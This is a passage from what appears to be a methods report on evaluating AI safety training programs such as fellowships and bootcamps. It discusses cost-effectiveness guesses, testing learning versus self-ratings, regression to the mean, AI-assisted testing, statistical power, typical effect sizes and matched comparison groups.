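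QARYs also deliberately exclude the work of politicians and lobbyists, so a fellowship that places people in government could look nearly worthless. The Center did not treat its own ranking as a reason to fund only socials, since socials are hard to expand.

### A ranking that depends on one guess

A smaller model makes it easier to see how one guess can decide a ranking. Suppose that a funder can spend $100,000 on a conference event for 400 researchers or on a fellowship for 10 people. Anyone who switches to safety research because of either program contributes 5 QARYs. The funder guesses that the event will cause 2% of attendees to switch and that the fellowship will cause half of its fellows to switch:

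Event: 400 × 0.02 × 5 = 40 QARYs, or 400 per $1 million

Fellowship: 10 × 0.5 × 5 = 25 QARYs, or 250 per $1 million

The event looks much more cost-effective than the fellowship if it leads eight of its 400 attendees to switch careers. If only four switch (1%), it produces 20 QARYs, or 200 per $1 million, and the fellowship is more cost-effective. Few organizers could tell from memory whether their event had changed four careers or eight.

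Such models are most useful because they can show which unknown is worth paying to measure. The funder already knows what the event costs and can count the people who come. When the Center varied the less contentious inputs, such as labor costs and the number of researchers on each competition entry, its results for the competition and the workshop changed fairly little compared with the thousandfold range for relevance. In Arb's figures, too, the camp's success rate is more uncertain than its budget, with possible success rates differing by a factor of 13 and possible budgets by a factor of 5.

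A model can also be used to estimate how much to spend on further research. Suppose the funder has $1 million, considers 1% and 2% equally likely, and could run either program at any scale with the same returns. Choosing the event without further research would yield 300 QARYs on average. A perfect study would let the funder choose the event if the answer was 2% and the fellowship if it was 1%, for an average of 325 QARYs before paying for the study. The study would therefore be worth up to about $77,000. It would need to follow both attendees and similar researchers who did not attend. The Center recommended the same approach for its own guesses about relevance, with future assessments comparing participants' research before and after a program with that of a control group.

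## Tests of what participants learned

A program can test what its participants know and can do within weeks, without waiting to see how their careers develop. Tests also avoid arguments about which jobs count as safety work. But programs more often ask participants how much they liked a course or how much they think they learned, and neither answer is a good substitute for a test.

### Kirkpatrick's four levels

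Evaluators of workplace training usually sort its outcomes into four levels, which Donald Kirkpatrick proposed in 1959 and 1960.

| Level | What it covers | Example for an alignment bootcamp | Share of company courses with such an evaluation, mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reaction | What participants thought of the training | Ratings of each session | Over 90% |
| 2. Learning | What they know and can do afterward | A test of whether they can find the flaws in an experiment | About a third |
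| 3. Behavior | What they do differently at work | Whether they use proper controls in their next project | About 10% |
| 4. Results | What their employer or field gains | Research that makes AI systems safer | Almost none |

The shares come from an industry survey cited in *A Meta-Analysis of the Relations Among Training Criteria* (Alliger, Tannenbaum and colleagues, 1998). The paper combined 111 correlations from 34 studies to examine whether the easy measures can substitute for the hard ones. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and is close to 0 if people who score high on one measure are no more likely than others to score high on the second. The last column below converts each correlation into a probability using the formula ½ + arcsin(r)/π, which assumes that both measures follow a bell curve.

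| First measure | Second measure | Average correlation (r) | Chance that someone in the top half on the first is in the top half on the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking the course | Knowledge right afterward | 0.02 | 51% |
| Finding the course useful | Knowledge right afterward | 0.26 | 58% |
| Knowledge right afterward | Performance at work | 0.11 | 54% |
| Skill shown during training | Performance at work | 0.18 | 56% |
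| Finding the course useful | Performance at work | 0.18 | 56% |

How much people liked a course is almost unrelated to how much they knew at the end of it. Their ratings of how useful it will be are a better predictor of learning, and predicted job performance as well as a demonstration of skill did, though that result comes from only three correlations. Alliger and colleagues suggest that trainees judging usefulness also consider whether their workplace will let them apply what they learned. The correlations also depend on whether the two measures cover the same material, averaging 0.16 when both closely matched the course content and 0.04 when only one did.

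Despite these weak correlations, a course can improve most people's work even if its final test is a poor guide to whose work will improve most. *Effectiveness of training in organizations* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 2003) found average effects of about 0.6 SD at all four levels. But the averages come from different sets of studies, with 234 estimates for learning and only 26 for results, and organizations may be more likely to measure results when they expect good ones. When the same meta-analysis compared learning with later behavior, effects shrank substantially, as Grossman et al. (2011) note. An AI safety program that finds an effect of 0.6 SD on its final test should therefore expect a smaller effect on participants' later work.

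### Feeling of learning and tested learning

A correlation among trainees doesn't show whether courses that people rate highly teach more than other courses. Deslauriers, McCarty and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Measuring actual learning versus feeling of learning* with 149 students in introductory physics at Harvard. They randomly divided the students into two groups. In a class on static equilibrium, one group worked on problems together before the instructor explained the solutions, while the other listened to a polished lecture on the same problems. The groups swapped formats for a class on fluids. Both formats used the same slides and handouts. After each class, the students rated how much they felt they had learned and then took a 12-question test.

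Students scored 0.46 SD higher on the test after the active class than after the lecture, but rated their learning 0.56 SD lower. The researchers think that students mistook the effort of solving problems for a sign that they were learning badly, while a fluent lecture made the material seem easy. A department that chose between the two formats by asking students would have picked the lecture, although students learned less from it. A bootcamp could make the same mistake by dropping its hardest exercises because of poor ratings.

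Participants don't always give the more effective format lower ratings. *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School* (Boedeker, Schlingmann and colleagues, 2024) used a similar design with 146 second-year medical students. The active sessions raised test scores by 0.27 SD and the feeling of learning by 0.56 SD. These students had already worked in teams during their first year, which may have made the active format less uncomfortable. *Active Learning in Research Methods Classes Is Associated with Higher Knowledge* (Allen and Baughman, 2016) reported a smaller experiment on research-methods workshops. Students who analyzed data from their own class had more knowledge and confidence than those who used a ready-made dataset, but were no more satisfied.

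People are also poor judges of how much they know. *Self-Assessment of Knowledge* (Sitzmann, Ely and colleagues, 2010), a meta-analysis, found that self-rated knowledge was more closely related to motivation and satisfaction than to learning. Nearly a third of the evaluation studies it examined had treated self-ratings as evidence of learning. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) lists the correlation between self-rated and tested knowledge in that meta-analysis as 0.27, from 137 studies and 16,951 people. It found an average correlation of 0.29 across 22 meta-analyses of many kinds of ability. Self-ratings were less accurate for complex and unfamiliar tasks, and AI safety research is both to a newcomer.

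Programs usually want to know how much participants improved, which is even harder for people to judge. *Can 1st-Year College Students Accurately Report Their Learning and Development?* (Bowman, 2010) compared students' estimates of their gains with gains measured over time and found small or virtually zero correlations.

Self-ratings also tend to bunch near the top of the scale. After the course described in *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026), 26 participants rated their mastery of six skills, and the ratings were close to the maximum for all six. That left little room for the ratings to rise, even if a revised course taught twice as much.

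### Why scores can rise without any teaching

Testing participants before and after a course is better than asking for their opinions, but scores can rise for reasons other than the course, such as practice. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) gave people a series of logic puzzles in a session that typically took less than an hour. Nobody taught them, but they saw the correct solution after each puzzle. The 75 participants who never used AI help placed 2.03 objects correctly per minute in the first phase and 3.86 in the last, a rise of 90%. If a course had taken place between the two phases, evaluators could easily have attributed the improvement to it.

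Another problem is that different people may take the two tests. *AI Advocate* (2026) judged a four-session training program effective partly because the share of people with the maximum score rose from 45.8% (21 people) to 61.7% (50 people). These figures imply that about 46 people took the first test and 81 took the second, so at least 35 took only the second. If the original 46 had learned nothing and 29 of the extra 35 had known the answers already, the result would have been the same. That is an extreme case, but comparing only people who took both tests would have ruled it out.

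Dropout can have a similar effect. In *A technical curriculum on language-oriented artificial intelligence in translation and specialised communication* (2026), average self-rated knowledge rose from 3.72 to 6.76 on a 0–10 scale, but 24 people answered before the course and only 15 afterward. According to the paper, students who were already comfortable with technology may have been more likely to stay.

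Self-ratings can also mislead because a course can change participants' standards. A beginner may rate their ability to design experiments at 7 out of 10, then learn about a dozen ways that experiments go wrong and give themselves a 6, even though they have improved. Asking participants at the end to rate both their starting and current ability, as EA Cambridge did, keeps the standard the same but relies on memory.

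Regression to the mean is harder to notice. Every test score includes some luck, such as which questions came up or how well the person slept. People with very low scores have usually had worse luck than average, so they tend to do better on a second test even if they have learned nothing. Suppose that scores have a mean of 60 and an SD of 10, and that 64% of their variance (the square of the SD) reflects lasting differences in skill. The lowest-scoring quarter will average about 47.3. If everyone takes an equally hard test a month later, with no course in between, that quarter's expected average is:

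60 − 0.64 × (60 − 47.3) = 51.9

The gain of 4.6 points (0.46 SD) is as large as the effect of active teaching at Harvard, but it is entirely due to luck. The highest-scoring quarter falls by the same amount, from 72.7 to 68.1, and the overall average stays at 60.

Selective programs face this problem in reverse. A fellowship that admits the top quarter on an entrance test and uses those scores as its baseline will underestimate what its fellows learned by about 4.6 points. It can avoid this by giving a new test on the first day, because luck on that test didn't affect who got in.

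Biology educators have argued about whether regression to the mean explained one set of results. Blumer and Beck reported that laboratory courses in which students planned their own investigations improved experimental design skills among the least-prepared students, those with the lowest scores on the first test. A critic, Furrow, replied that these students' scores might have risen anyway. Blumer and Beck answered that graders had marked open-ended responses against a 10-point rubric (a list of what earns points), so students were unlikely to gain a point by guessing. This is a fair point about guessing, but scores also depend on attention and effort, which vary from day to day. The best-prepared students' scores fell on the more advanced parts of the test. Blumer and Beck attributed this to low motivation, but regression to the mean would also lower those scores. A comparison group that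 took both tests without the course would have helped to settle the argument.

Other activities can also raise scores during a long program. *Self-Efficacy and Performance of Research Skills among First-Semester Bioscience Doctoral Students* reports that 45 PhD students improved on a 14-question test of experimental design over a semester. They took a course that taught the subject, but they also did laboratory work, and most took a separate statistics course. The test was good, but the study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the gain came from the course.

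### How to build a better test

An instructor who writes the test may teach the answers, even without meaning to. Deslauriers and colleagues prevented this by having someone who had not seen the course materials write the questions from a list of learning objectives. The instructors never saw the test. Boedeker and colleagues used the same approach, with three faculty members writing the questions. AI safety programs could do this cheaply by exchanging learning objectives and writing each other's tests.

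The next step is to try the test on people outside the study. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, went through five versions of a quiz on a programming library. Screen recordings from one trial showed people scrolling between questions to work out the answers, so the researchers spread the questions over several pages. They also registered their scoring rubric before the main study began, which meant they could not adjust it to suit the results.

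A test should also match what the course tried to teach. *Workshop Benefits* recounts Rochelle Tractenberg's response to a study of boot camps for PhD students. Tractenberg argued that short workshops mostly teach basic knowledge and shouldn't be judged by participants' scholarly output. A one-week course on the inner workings of language models should at least teach people to use the methods it covered. If they can't use them, evaluators have little reason to check whether the course affected their publications.

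Multiple-choice questions can check whether people understand a method, but not whether they can do research with it. A work sample, a short piece of the job itself, tests that ability more directly. For alignment training, an evaluator could write a four-page report on an experiment that supposedly removed deceptive behavior from a language model, with five deliberate flaws. For example, the test prompts might overlap with the training prompts, or the conclusions might cover all deception when the experiment tested only one kind. Participants would have 90 minutes to list the flaws, explain how each could change the conclusion and propose a better experiment.

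The rubric could give up to three points for each planted flaw: one for finding it, one for explaining why it matters and one for a workable fix. It should deduct a point for each mistaken objection, or participants could score well by listing every problem they can think of. It should also give credit for real flaws that the evaluator did not plant.

Two experts who did not teach the course would then score every answer separately. To blind them, the evaluator would remove names and dates and shuffle the answers, so that the experts could not tell which were written before the course, after it, or by people who never took it. Nobody should see the same report twice, so the evaluator needs two reports, A and B. Half the participants would get A before the course and B after it, and the other half the reverse, so that any difference in difficulty between the reports cancels out.

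The evaluation should report how well the experts agreed, because a score that depends on who marked it is of little use. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading. If each expert passes 80% of the answers, they will agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Cohen's kappa, a common measure, corrects for this. If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is:

(0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

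The experts' agreement is then halfway between chance and perfect agreement. For scores out of 15, the correlation between the two experts' scores is more informative, and averaging the scores makes the result more reliable. If the correlation is 0.6, about 60% of the variance in one expert's scores reflects real differences between answers. For the average of the two, the figure is 2 × 0.6 / (1 + 0.6), or 75%.

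Safety researchers often disagree about what good research looks like, but a replication task leaves less room for disagreement. Participants could have two days and a fixed amount of computing time to reproduce one number from a published paper. Graders would check whether the code runs, whether the number falls within an agreed margin and whether the participant recorded any choices the paper left out. This mostly tests engineering and care, so a program that aims to improve research judgment should use the flawed report instead.

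A test on the last day can't show whether the learning lasted, so the evaluator should repeat it with new material three to six months later. Alliger and colleagues found only two studies that correlated knowledge right after training with later knowledge, with a modest average correlation of 0.35. Later scores were no better than immediate ones at predicting job performance, but the retest is meant to measure retention. Whether any such score predicts research output is a separate question. In a robotics and AI course described in *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), only 3 of 13 trainees took the final test because of a scheduling mistake. To reduce the risk of low turnout, a program could book the retest before participants leave and pay them to take it.

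### Testing people with and without AI tools

Participants can ask an AI system to criticize an experiment or write the code for a replication, so a take-home test may measure the AI system more than the person. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers 393 applicants for its summer 2026 fellowship who took an optional exercise in evaluating a hypothetical research direction. MATS flagged 24 of them for misusing AI tools. Those 24 scored 64.2 on average, compared with 64.4 for applicants in MATS's top tier and 53.2 for those who met expectations. Mentors ranked only 3 of the 24, compared with 26 of the 55 in the top tier, so the flags seem to have mattered. But an applicant who misused AI undetected would have kept the benefit of a high score.

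Telling participants not to use AI does not stop all of them. In a pilot study by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants in the group without AI used it anyway. In a second pilot with stricter warnings, about 25% still did. The researchers then moved to a platform that allowed screen recording, which let them confirm that participants were following the rules. A program that wants to test unaided skill should record screens or hold the test in a supervised room. It could also ask each participant to defend their answer aloud for ten minutes.

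People can perform well with AI while learning less. In their main experiment, Shen and Tamkin gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with an unfamiliar library, and let a randomly chosen half use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group that had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower out of 27 (0.74 SD) and had not completed the tasks significantly faster. Participants who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged less than 40% on the quiz, while those who used it to understand the library averaged 65% or more. These subgroups had only two to seven people each, and participants chose how to use the assistant, so the way they used it may not explain the difference in their scores.

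Experiments in mathematics have found the same pattern. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high school students. Unrestricted access to GPT-4 raised students' performance in practice sessions by 48%, but on a later exam without it they scored 17% lower than students who had never had access. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that a version of the AI designed to support learning largely avoided this harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group could ask an AI assistant for the answers. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems, that group did worse and gave up more easily than the other participants.

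Most of these tests came soon after practice, and *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* notes that none of the recent experiments it reviews can replace a delayed test of whether people can check AI output for themselves. The tests are also about learning basic skills, and researchers who already have those skills may lose less by using AI. Still, a bootcamp that lets participants use AI for every exercise can't assume that those who finish them have learned the material.

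Participants should have the tools they would have at work if a test is meant to predict how well they will do the job, but they should work without AI if it is meant to show whether they understand an experiment well enough to notice when an AI system is wrong about it. Most alignment programs care about both, and could use the flawed report to test each. Participants would first criticize one report without AI. They would then receive a second report with an AI-written critique that misses two of the flaws and includes one that doesn't exist, and correct the critique using any tools they liked.

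Tests that let participants use AI need two further precautions. First, everyone should use the same version of the model each time, because models improve quickly and higher scores in June than in January may reflect a better model rather than better researchers. Second, the evaluator should have the AI system attempt the task alone and mix its answers with the participants' before the blinded experts score them. If the system scores 11 out of 15 alone and participants using it average 12, they are adding only one point.

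## How large a study must be and what effects to expect

A good test can still miss a real effect if too few people take it. Statistical power is the chance that a study finds a statistically significant effect when an effect of a stated size exists. By the usual standard, an effect is significant if its 95% confidence interval excludes zero. Researchers usually aim for 80% power, so they accept a one-in-five chance of missing an effect of the size they planned for.

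### The minimum detectable effect

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a study of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. To calculate it, take N people, half of them in the program, and measure the outcome in SDs. The average for each half varies by chance with a variance of 2/N, so the difference between the two averages has a variance of 4/N. The square root of that is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimate:

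Standard error = 2/√N

An estimate is significant at the 5% level (two-sided) if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates from repeated studies would form a bell curve around the true effect, and 80% of them would be higher than a point 0.84 standard errors below it. For 80% of estimates to be significant, the true effect must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

Minimum detectable effect = 2.8 × 2/√N = 5.6/√N

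| People in the study (both groups) | Minimum detectable effect | Power if the true effect is 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.72 SD | 12% |
| 120 | 0.51 SD | 19% |
| 240 | 0.36 SD | 34% |
| 400 | 0.28 SD | 52% |
| 784 | 0.20 SD | 80% |
| 3,136 | 0.10 SD | Over 99% |

A study comparing one ARENA cohort of 30 with 30 people who did not attend would reliably detect only an effect of at least 0.72 SD, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 76th.

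An evaluator who knows what effect to look for can rearrange the formula to get the required sample, (5.6/effect)². Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes 784 people and detecting 0.1 SD takes about 3,100, since halving the effect quadruples the required sample.

For a yes-or-no outcome, such as having a safety job, the number of people needed in each group is:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

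Here p₁ is the share of people who would have the job without the program, p₂ is the share who would have it with the program, and 7.84 is 2.8 squared. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% takes about 385 people per group, while detecting a rise from 50% to 70% takes about 90. In the earlier example of a program that filled its places by lottery, the share rose from 65% to 80%. Detecting that rise would take about 135 people per group. A study with 100 per group would have 67% power to detect it, and one with 30 per group would have 26%.

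### Effects in education and job training

Many researchers still judge effects by a rule that the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in the 1960s, in which 0.2 SD is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Cohen based it on a handful of tightly controlled laboratory experiments, mostly with undergraduates. Kraft (2020), in *Interpreting Effect Sizes of Education Interventions*, argues that effects Cohen would call small are large compared with what most real programs achieve.

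Kraft collected 1,942 effects on standardized test scores from 747 randomized trials of education programs, from preschool to the end of high school. The median was 0.10 SD. Kraft proposed calling an effect small if it is below 0.05 SD, medium from 0.05 up to 0.20, and large from 0.20 upward. Ninety percent of the effects were no larger than 0.47 SD, so a 120-person study would be too small to reliably detect more than nine in ten of them. In a later article, Kraft (2023), in *The Effect-Size Benchmark That Matters Most*, found that 36% were below 0.05 SD. The median is also 0.10 SD for randomized trials in low- and middle-income countries, according to Evans and Yuan (2022), in *How Big Are Effect Sizes in International Education Studies?*

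The average effect is even smaller in large trials whose funders require publication whatever the result. *Rigorous Large-Scale Educational RCTs are Often Uninformative* (Lortie-Forgues and Inglis, 2019) reviewed 141 such trials from a British and an American funder and found an average effect of 0.06 SD. With an effect of that size, a random pupil from the program group outscores a random pupil from the comparison group 51.7% of the time, according to Loughborough University's *Uninformative trials and their causes*.

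The trials had a median of 2,386 pupils, but their 95% confidence intervals were still 0.30 SD wide on average. An interval of that width around an estimate of 0.06 SD would run from −0.09 to 0.21, which includes both slightly harmful effects and effects that Kraft would call large. Lortie-Forgues and Inglis judged 40% of the trials uninformative because the results did not clearly favor either an effective program or an ineffective one.

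More recent results from the British funder, the Education Endowment Foundation, are similar. Uwimpuhwe, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *IPD meta-analysis*, combined its trials to estimate effects on pupils whose first language is not English. The average effect was 0.058 SD in literacy and 0.028 SD in mathematics, and the mathematics result was not distinguishable from zero. Effects on other pupils were nearly the same.

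AI safety programs usually aim to influence careers more than test scores, and the closest large body of evidence is on programs for unemployed people. *What Works?* (Card, Kluve and Weber, 2015) combined more than 200 studies of training, job-search assistance and subsidized work.

| Time since the program | Average rise in employment | Average effect size | People needed to detect that effect size |
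|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 1.6 points | 0.04 SD | 19,600 |
| 1 to 2 years | 5.4 points | 0.12 SD | About 2,200 |
| Over 2 years | 8.7 points | 0.19 SD | About 870 |

The percentage points come from a 2017 revision of Card and colleagues' paper and the effect sizes from the original version, so the two columns don't match exactly. A few programs with very large effects raise the averages, and the median effects were 1.0, 3.0 and 4.9 points. For comparison, Card and colleagues note that American men with a two- or three-year college degree are about 10 points more likely to be employed than those who finished only high school.

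The rise over time came mainly from training programs. People often stop looking for work while in training, and any benefit takes time to outweigh that delay. AI safety fellowships could show the same pattern. A MATS fellow who takes a funded extension of 6 to 12 months may not look for a job until it ends, so a comparison six months after the main program could make MATS look useless or even harmful.

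### Why some training appears to have enormous effects

Studies of short, intensive courses often report much larger effects. *Effects of Postgraduate Medical Education "Boot Camps" on Clinical Skills* (Blackmore, Austin and colleagues, 2014) combined 15 studies of courses that prepare doctors for new roles, mostly in surgery. The courses lasted 4 to 160 hours and had 6 to 47 participants. On average, clinical skills improved by 1.78 SD, knowledge by 2.08 SD and confidence by 1.89 SD. The effect on skills is about 18 times Kraft's median, and a study of about a dozen people could detect an effect that large.

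Part of the explanation is that the tests closely matched the teaching. Trainees practiced tasks such as suturing or inserting a chest tube, and the tests covered the same kinds of tasks. Kraft reports that effects on specialized tests aligned with a program are often two to four times larger than on broad state tests. An extreme case comes from experiments that the psychologist Benjamin Bloom described in 1984, in which children tutored for three or four weeks in probability or cartography outperformed children in ordinary classes by 2 SD on tests of those subjects. That is 8 to 20 times the effect that daily tutoring for a whole school year had on standardized mathematics tests in several recent studies.

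A large effect on a test that closely matches the training can still be real. Someone who has never inserted a chest tube or used a particular programming library will improve a great deal with a day's practice. But the result shows only that people learned that task, so a program meant to produce better researchers also needs a broader test.

Thirteen of the 15 boot camp studies tested trainees immediately after the course, before they had much time to forget. Effects on learning tend to shrink over the following months, whereas the employment effects of training tend to grow. An evaluation that measures both on the last day will probably overestimate the lasting effect on skill and underestimate the effect on careers.

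The same 13 studies compared trainees' scores before and after the course, and most had no control group to rule out practice effects. But missing control groups can't fully explain the large effect, because the average was even larger, at 2.73 SD, in the four studies that compared trainees' clinical skills with those of other doctors. That estimate is imprecise (interval 1.36 to 4.07), and Blackmore and colleagues say that none of the 15 studies selected trainees at random.

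Small studies also exaggerate effects because only large estimates reach statistical significance. If the true effect is 0.2 SD, a 60-person study will find a significant benefit only if its estimate is above 0.51 SD, so any such finding will be at least two and a half times too large. *Quantifying "Promising Trials Bias" in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (2022) examines this problem in 22 trials with promising results. The problem probably helps explain why the median effect in Kraft's data was 0.24 SD in studies of up to 100 people but 0.03 SD in studies of more than 2,000. Some of the difference may be real, because intensive programs cost more and are therefore more likely to be tested on small groups.

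Even converting results to SDs can mislead. Rossiter, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes*, examined 197 studies of education programs in low- and middle-income countries. On reading tests that researchers had designed themselves, one more correct answer corresponded to anywhere from 0.08 to 0.80 SD. Rossiter and colleagues recommend reporting the raw result too. For the flawed-report test described earlier, an evaluator could say that participants found 3.4 of the five flaws on average, compared with 2.6 for people who did not take the course.

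### What changes the required sample

The sample sizes so far apply when people's outcomes are independent of one another, nobody drops out, the evaluator knows nothing about participants beforehand, and the two groups were alike at the start. Comparing people on either side of an admission cutoff takes a larger sample.

**Information from before the program.** Adjusting for baseline covariates, such as entrance test scores or years of research experience, can make the estimate more precise. If they explain a share R² of the variance in outcomes, the required sample is multiplied by 1 − R². For example, if entrance and final test scores have a correlation of 0.64, the entrance test explains 41% of the variance in final scores (0.64²), and the sample needed to detect 0.2 SD falls from 784 to about 460. Employment is probably harder to predict. If baseline data explain 10% of its variance,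 the sample falls only to about 710.

Selective programs reject far more people than they admit, so evaluators may be able to detect smaller effects by following more nonparticipants than participants. Comparing 120 fellows with 120 nonparticipants gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.36 SD. With 600 nonparticipants, it falls to 0.28 SD. Adding more nonparticipants could not bring it below 0.26 SD, because the outcomes of the 120 fellows would still vary by chance.

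**Fellows who share a mentor.** Five fellows with the same excellent mentor may all do well, and they may even be co-authors of the same paper. Their outcomes therefore provide less information than those of five unrelated people. The design effect measures how much larger a sample must be to make up for this:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

In this formula, m is the number of fellows per mentor and ρ is the share of the variance in outcomes that comes from differences between mentors' groups. With five fellows per mentor and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, so 120 fellows provide only as much information as 67 independent ones. If people in the comparison group share no mentors, the design effect applies only to the fellows, and the total sample needed to detect 0.2 SD rises from 784 to about 1,100.

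Each fellow added to an existing mentor provides less information than the last. With a ρ of 0.2, fifty fellows under one mentor provide less information than five independent fellows. Recruiting more mentors is more useful to the evaluator, and MATS is already well placed, with 100 mentors for 120 fellows. In schools, sharing teachers has a large effect. The simple formula gives a minimum detectable effect of 0.11 SD for a trial with 2,386 pupils, but the median minimum detectable effect in Lortie-Forgues and Inglis's review was 0.17 SD.

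An evaluator who expects to lose track of 20% of people must start with 980 to finish with 784. If only 46% responded, as in MATS's 2024 survey, the evaluator would need to start with about 1,700. As with alumni surveys, starting with more people does not remove the bias caused by people dropping out.

**A study needs more people if some of its comparison group finds other training.** If a fellowship raises skill by 0.4 SD compared with no training, a study needs 196 people to detect the effect. But if half of the comparison group joins an equally good fellowship, the difference between the groups shrinks to 0.2 SD and the required sample quadruples to 784. Kraft gives a similar explanation for why Head Start, an American preschool program, appears less effective than the earlier Perry Preschool program. Most children in the Head Start comparison group attended another center, while almost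 all of those in the Perry comparison group were at home.

If a few people produce most of a cohort's valuable research, as some organizers may expect, the total value of that research is extremely hard to compare between groups. For example, if 98 of every 100 participants each produce research worth 1 unit and the other two each produce 100 units, those two account for 67% of the total. The average is about 3 units, but the SD is about 14. A program that makes everyone 20% more productive would raise the average by only 0.6 units, or 0.04 SD, and a study would need about 21,000 people to detect that.

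A single cohort provides almost no information about how often a program produces exceptional researchers. If each participant has a 2% chance of being exceptional, 13% of 100-person cohorts will have no exceptional researchers and 14% will have at least four. Two organizers could run identical programs, and one could appear to have failed while the other looked twice as good as average.

Evaluators can reduce the problem by analyzing the logarithm of output, which measures proportional changes and gives less weight to extreme values. In this example, about 390 people would be enough to detect the 20% improvement. But the logarithm gives a 20% gain by an ordinary researcher the same weight as a 20% gain by an exceptional one, although the second is worth 100 times as much. The logarithm is also undefined for anyone who has produced nothing. A program that mainly aims to create exceptional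 researchers would have to count them instead. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% of participants takes about 1,140 people per group.

### Whether a fellowship should beat school programs

Evaluators have good reason to expect larger effects from an intensive AI safety fellowship than from a typical school program. Most school programs make small changes to an education that pupils are already getting, whereas a fellow may go from no research experience to 12 weeks of full-time research with an expert. MATS spends $27,000 per summer fellow on the stipend and computing alone, while Kraft classes a school program as expensive if it costs more than $4,000 per pupil. Mentors can also directly help fellows get jobs, the main outcome of a fellowship, by providing references and introductions to employers.

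Time and money don't guarantee a large effect, though. Kraft notes that by fifth grade, pupils improve by about 0.40 SD or less over a school year, and that schooling accounts for only around 40% of that gain. More than 1,000 hours of teaching, about twice the hours in a 12-week fellowship, therefore add at most about 0.16 SD. Research ability may be just as slow to change, because fellows have already spent years acquiring it.

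Selection also limits what a fellowship can add. If 65% of fellows would have found safety jobs anyway, the fellowship can raise that share by at most 35 percentage points, and only if every fellow gets a safety job. Programs with promising early results also often do worse when they expand. The US Department of Education funded 67 education programs because of earlier evidence that they worked, but only 12 had significant positive effects at a larger scale.

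Larger effects are most plausible for skills that fellows had never practiced and for jobs in the first few years, and least plausible for general research ability and later research output. No published comparisons settle the question, so evaluators have to use judgment to choose the effect size they plan for.

*Hypothesizing an effect size by considering individual variation* (Gelman, Krefman and colleagues, 2026) suggests starting with the effect on someone for whom the program works as intended, then allowing for everyone else. By default, it assumes that half of people are unaffected and that the rest gain half of the ideal effect on average, so the overall average is a quarter of the ideal. If organizers believe that a successful fellowship raises someone's chance of a safety job by 40 percentage points, they should plan to detect an average effect of 10 points. If the chance without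 the fellowship is 50%, this raises the required sample from about 17 people per group to 385.

By this measure, a full-time fellowship has no effect on participants who would have found a safety job regardless. They could easily be half of a selective cohort, so it is plausible to assume that half of the participants are unaffected.

A small pilot is a poor substitute for this reasoning. Gelman and colleagues describe a pilot with 200 people that estimates an effect of 4 points with a standard error of 4 points. If the true effect is 1 point, researchers who base their sample size on the pilot's estimate will recruit a sixteenth of the people they need.

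Planning for an effect of 0.5 SD seems reasonable for a last-day test of exactly what a course taught, but 0.2 SD is safer for a broader test several months later. For jobs, an effect of 10 percentage points is optimistic by the standards of programs for unemployed people. Detecting a 10-point effect requires 385 participants, which would take four MATS cohorts of 120 or thirteen ARENA cohorts of 30 (ARENA has run nine). For groups too small to support a useful statistical test, *"Medium-n studies" in computing education conferences* (Guerzhoy, 2023) recommends detailed qualitative analysis instead.

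Programs could also combine their data. Żurek expects 2,000 or more people to complete research fellowships in 2026. If all the fellowships measured the same outcomes for these people and for a similar number of nonparticipants, the sample from that year alone would be large enough to detect an average effect of 0.1 SD, but not to tell which fellowships produced it.

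## Comparisons with people who did not take part

The accuracy of an estimate based on people who did not take part depends on how closely they resemble the participants, so evaluators spend most of their effort finding nonparticipants who had similar prospects at the start.

### Matching on what applicants had already done

A matched comparison uses information from before the program to find nonparticipants who resemble the participants. *Long-Term Effects from Early Exposure to Research* (Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness, 2019) is a good example from research training. It covers a program in which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) brought new doctors to its campus for two or three years of supervised research. Taking part counted as military service, so during the Vietnam War the program attracted many doctors who might otherwise have had no interest in research.

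The comparison became possible in 2015, when an archivist found the index cards of unsuccessful applicants. The study covers 3,075 men who applied between 1965 and 1975, passed a first screen and came for an interview. Of these, 1,929 attended the program and 1,146 did not. The researchers followed their careers to 2017 using public records and lost track of only 13 other applicants.

Attendees had stronger records from the start. They were more likely to have published, to hold a PhD and to come from a leading medical school. Azoulay and colleagues therefore used these characteristics to estimate each applicant's chance of attending, and gave more weight to attendees who had been unlikely to attend and non-attendees who had been likely to. For example, if 100 applicants each had an 80% chance of attending and 80 did, each attendee gets a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and each of the other 20 gets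 a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each group then counts as 100 people with an 80% chance of attending.

| Outcome | Attended | Did not attend | Estimated effect after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First job after training was in research | 69% | 46% | 17 percentage points |
| First job after training was in academia | 76% | 57% | 11 percentage points |
| Publications | 77.8 | 37.3 | 64% more after training |
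| Joined the research elite (a Nobel Prize or similar honor) | 7.7% | 2.2% | 1.77 times the odds |

The abstract describes attendees as "twice as likely" to choose research positions, but "twice" refers to the odds. A rise from 46% to 63% makes someone about 1.4 times as likely.

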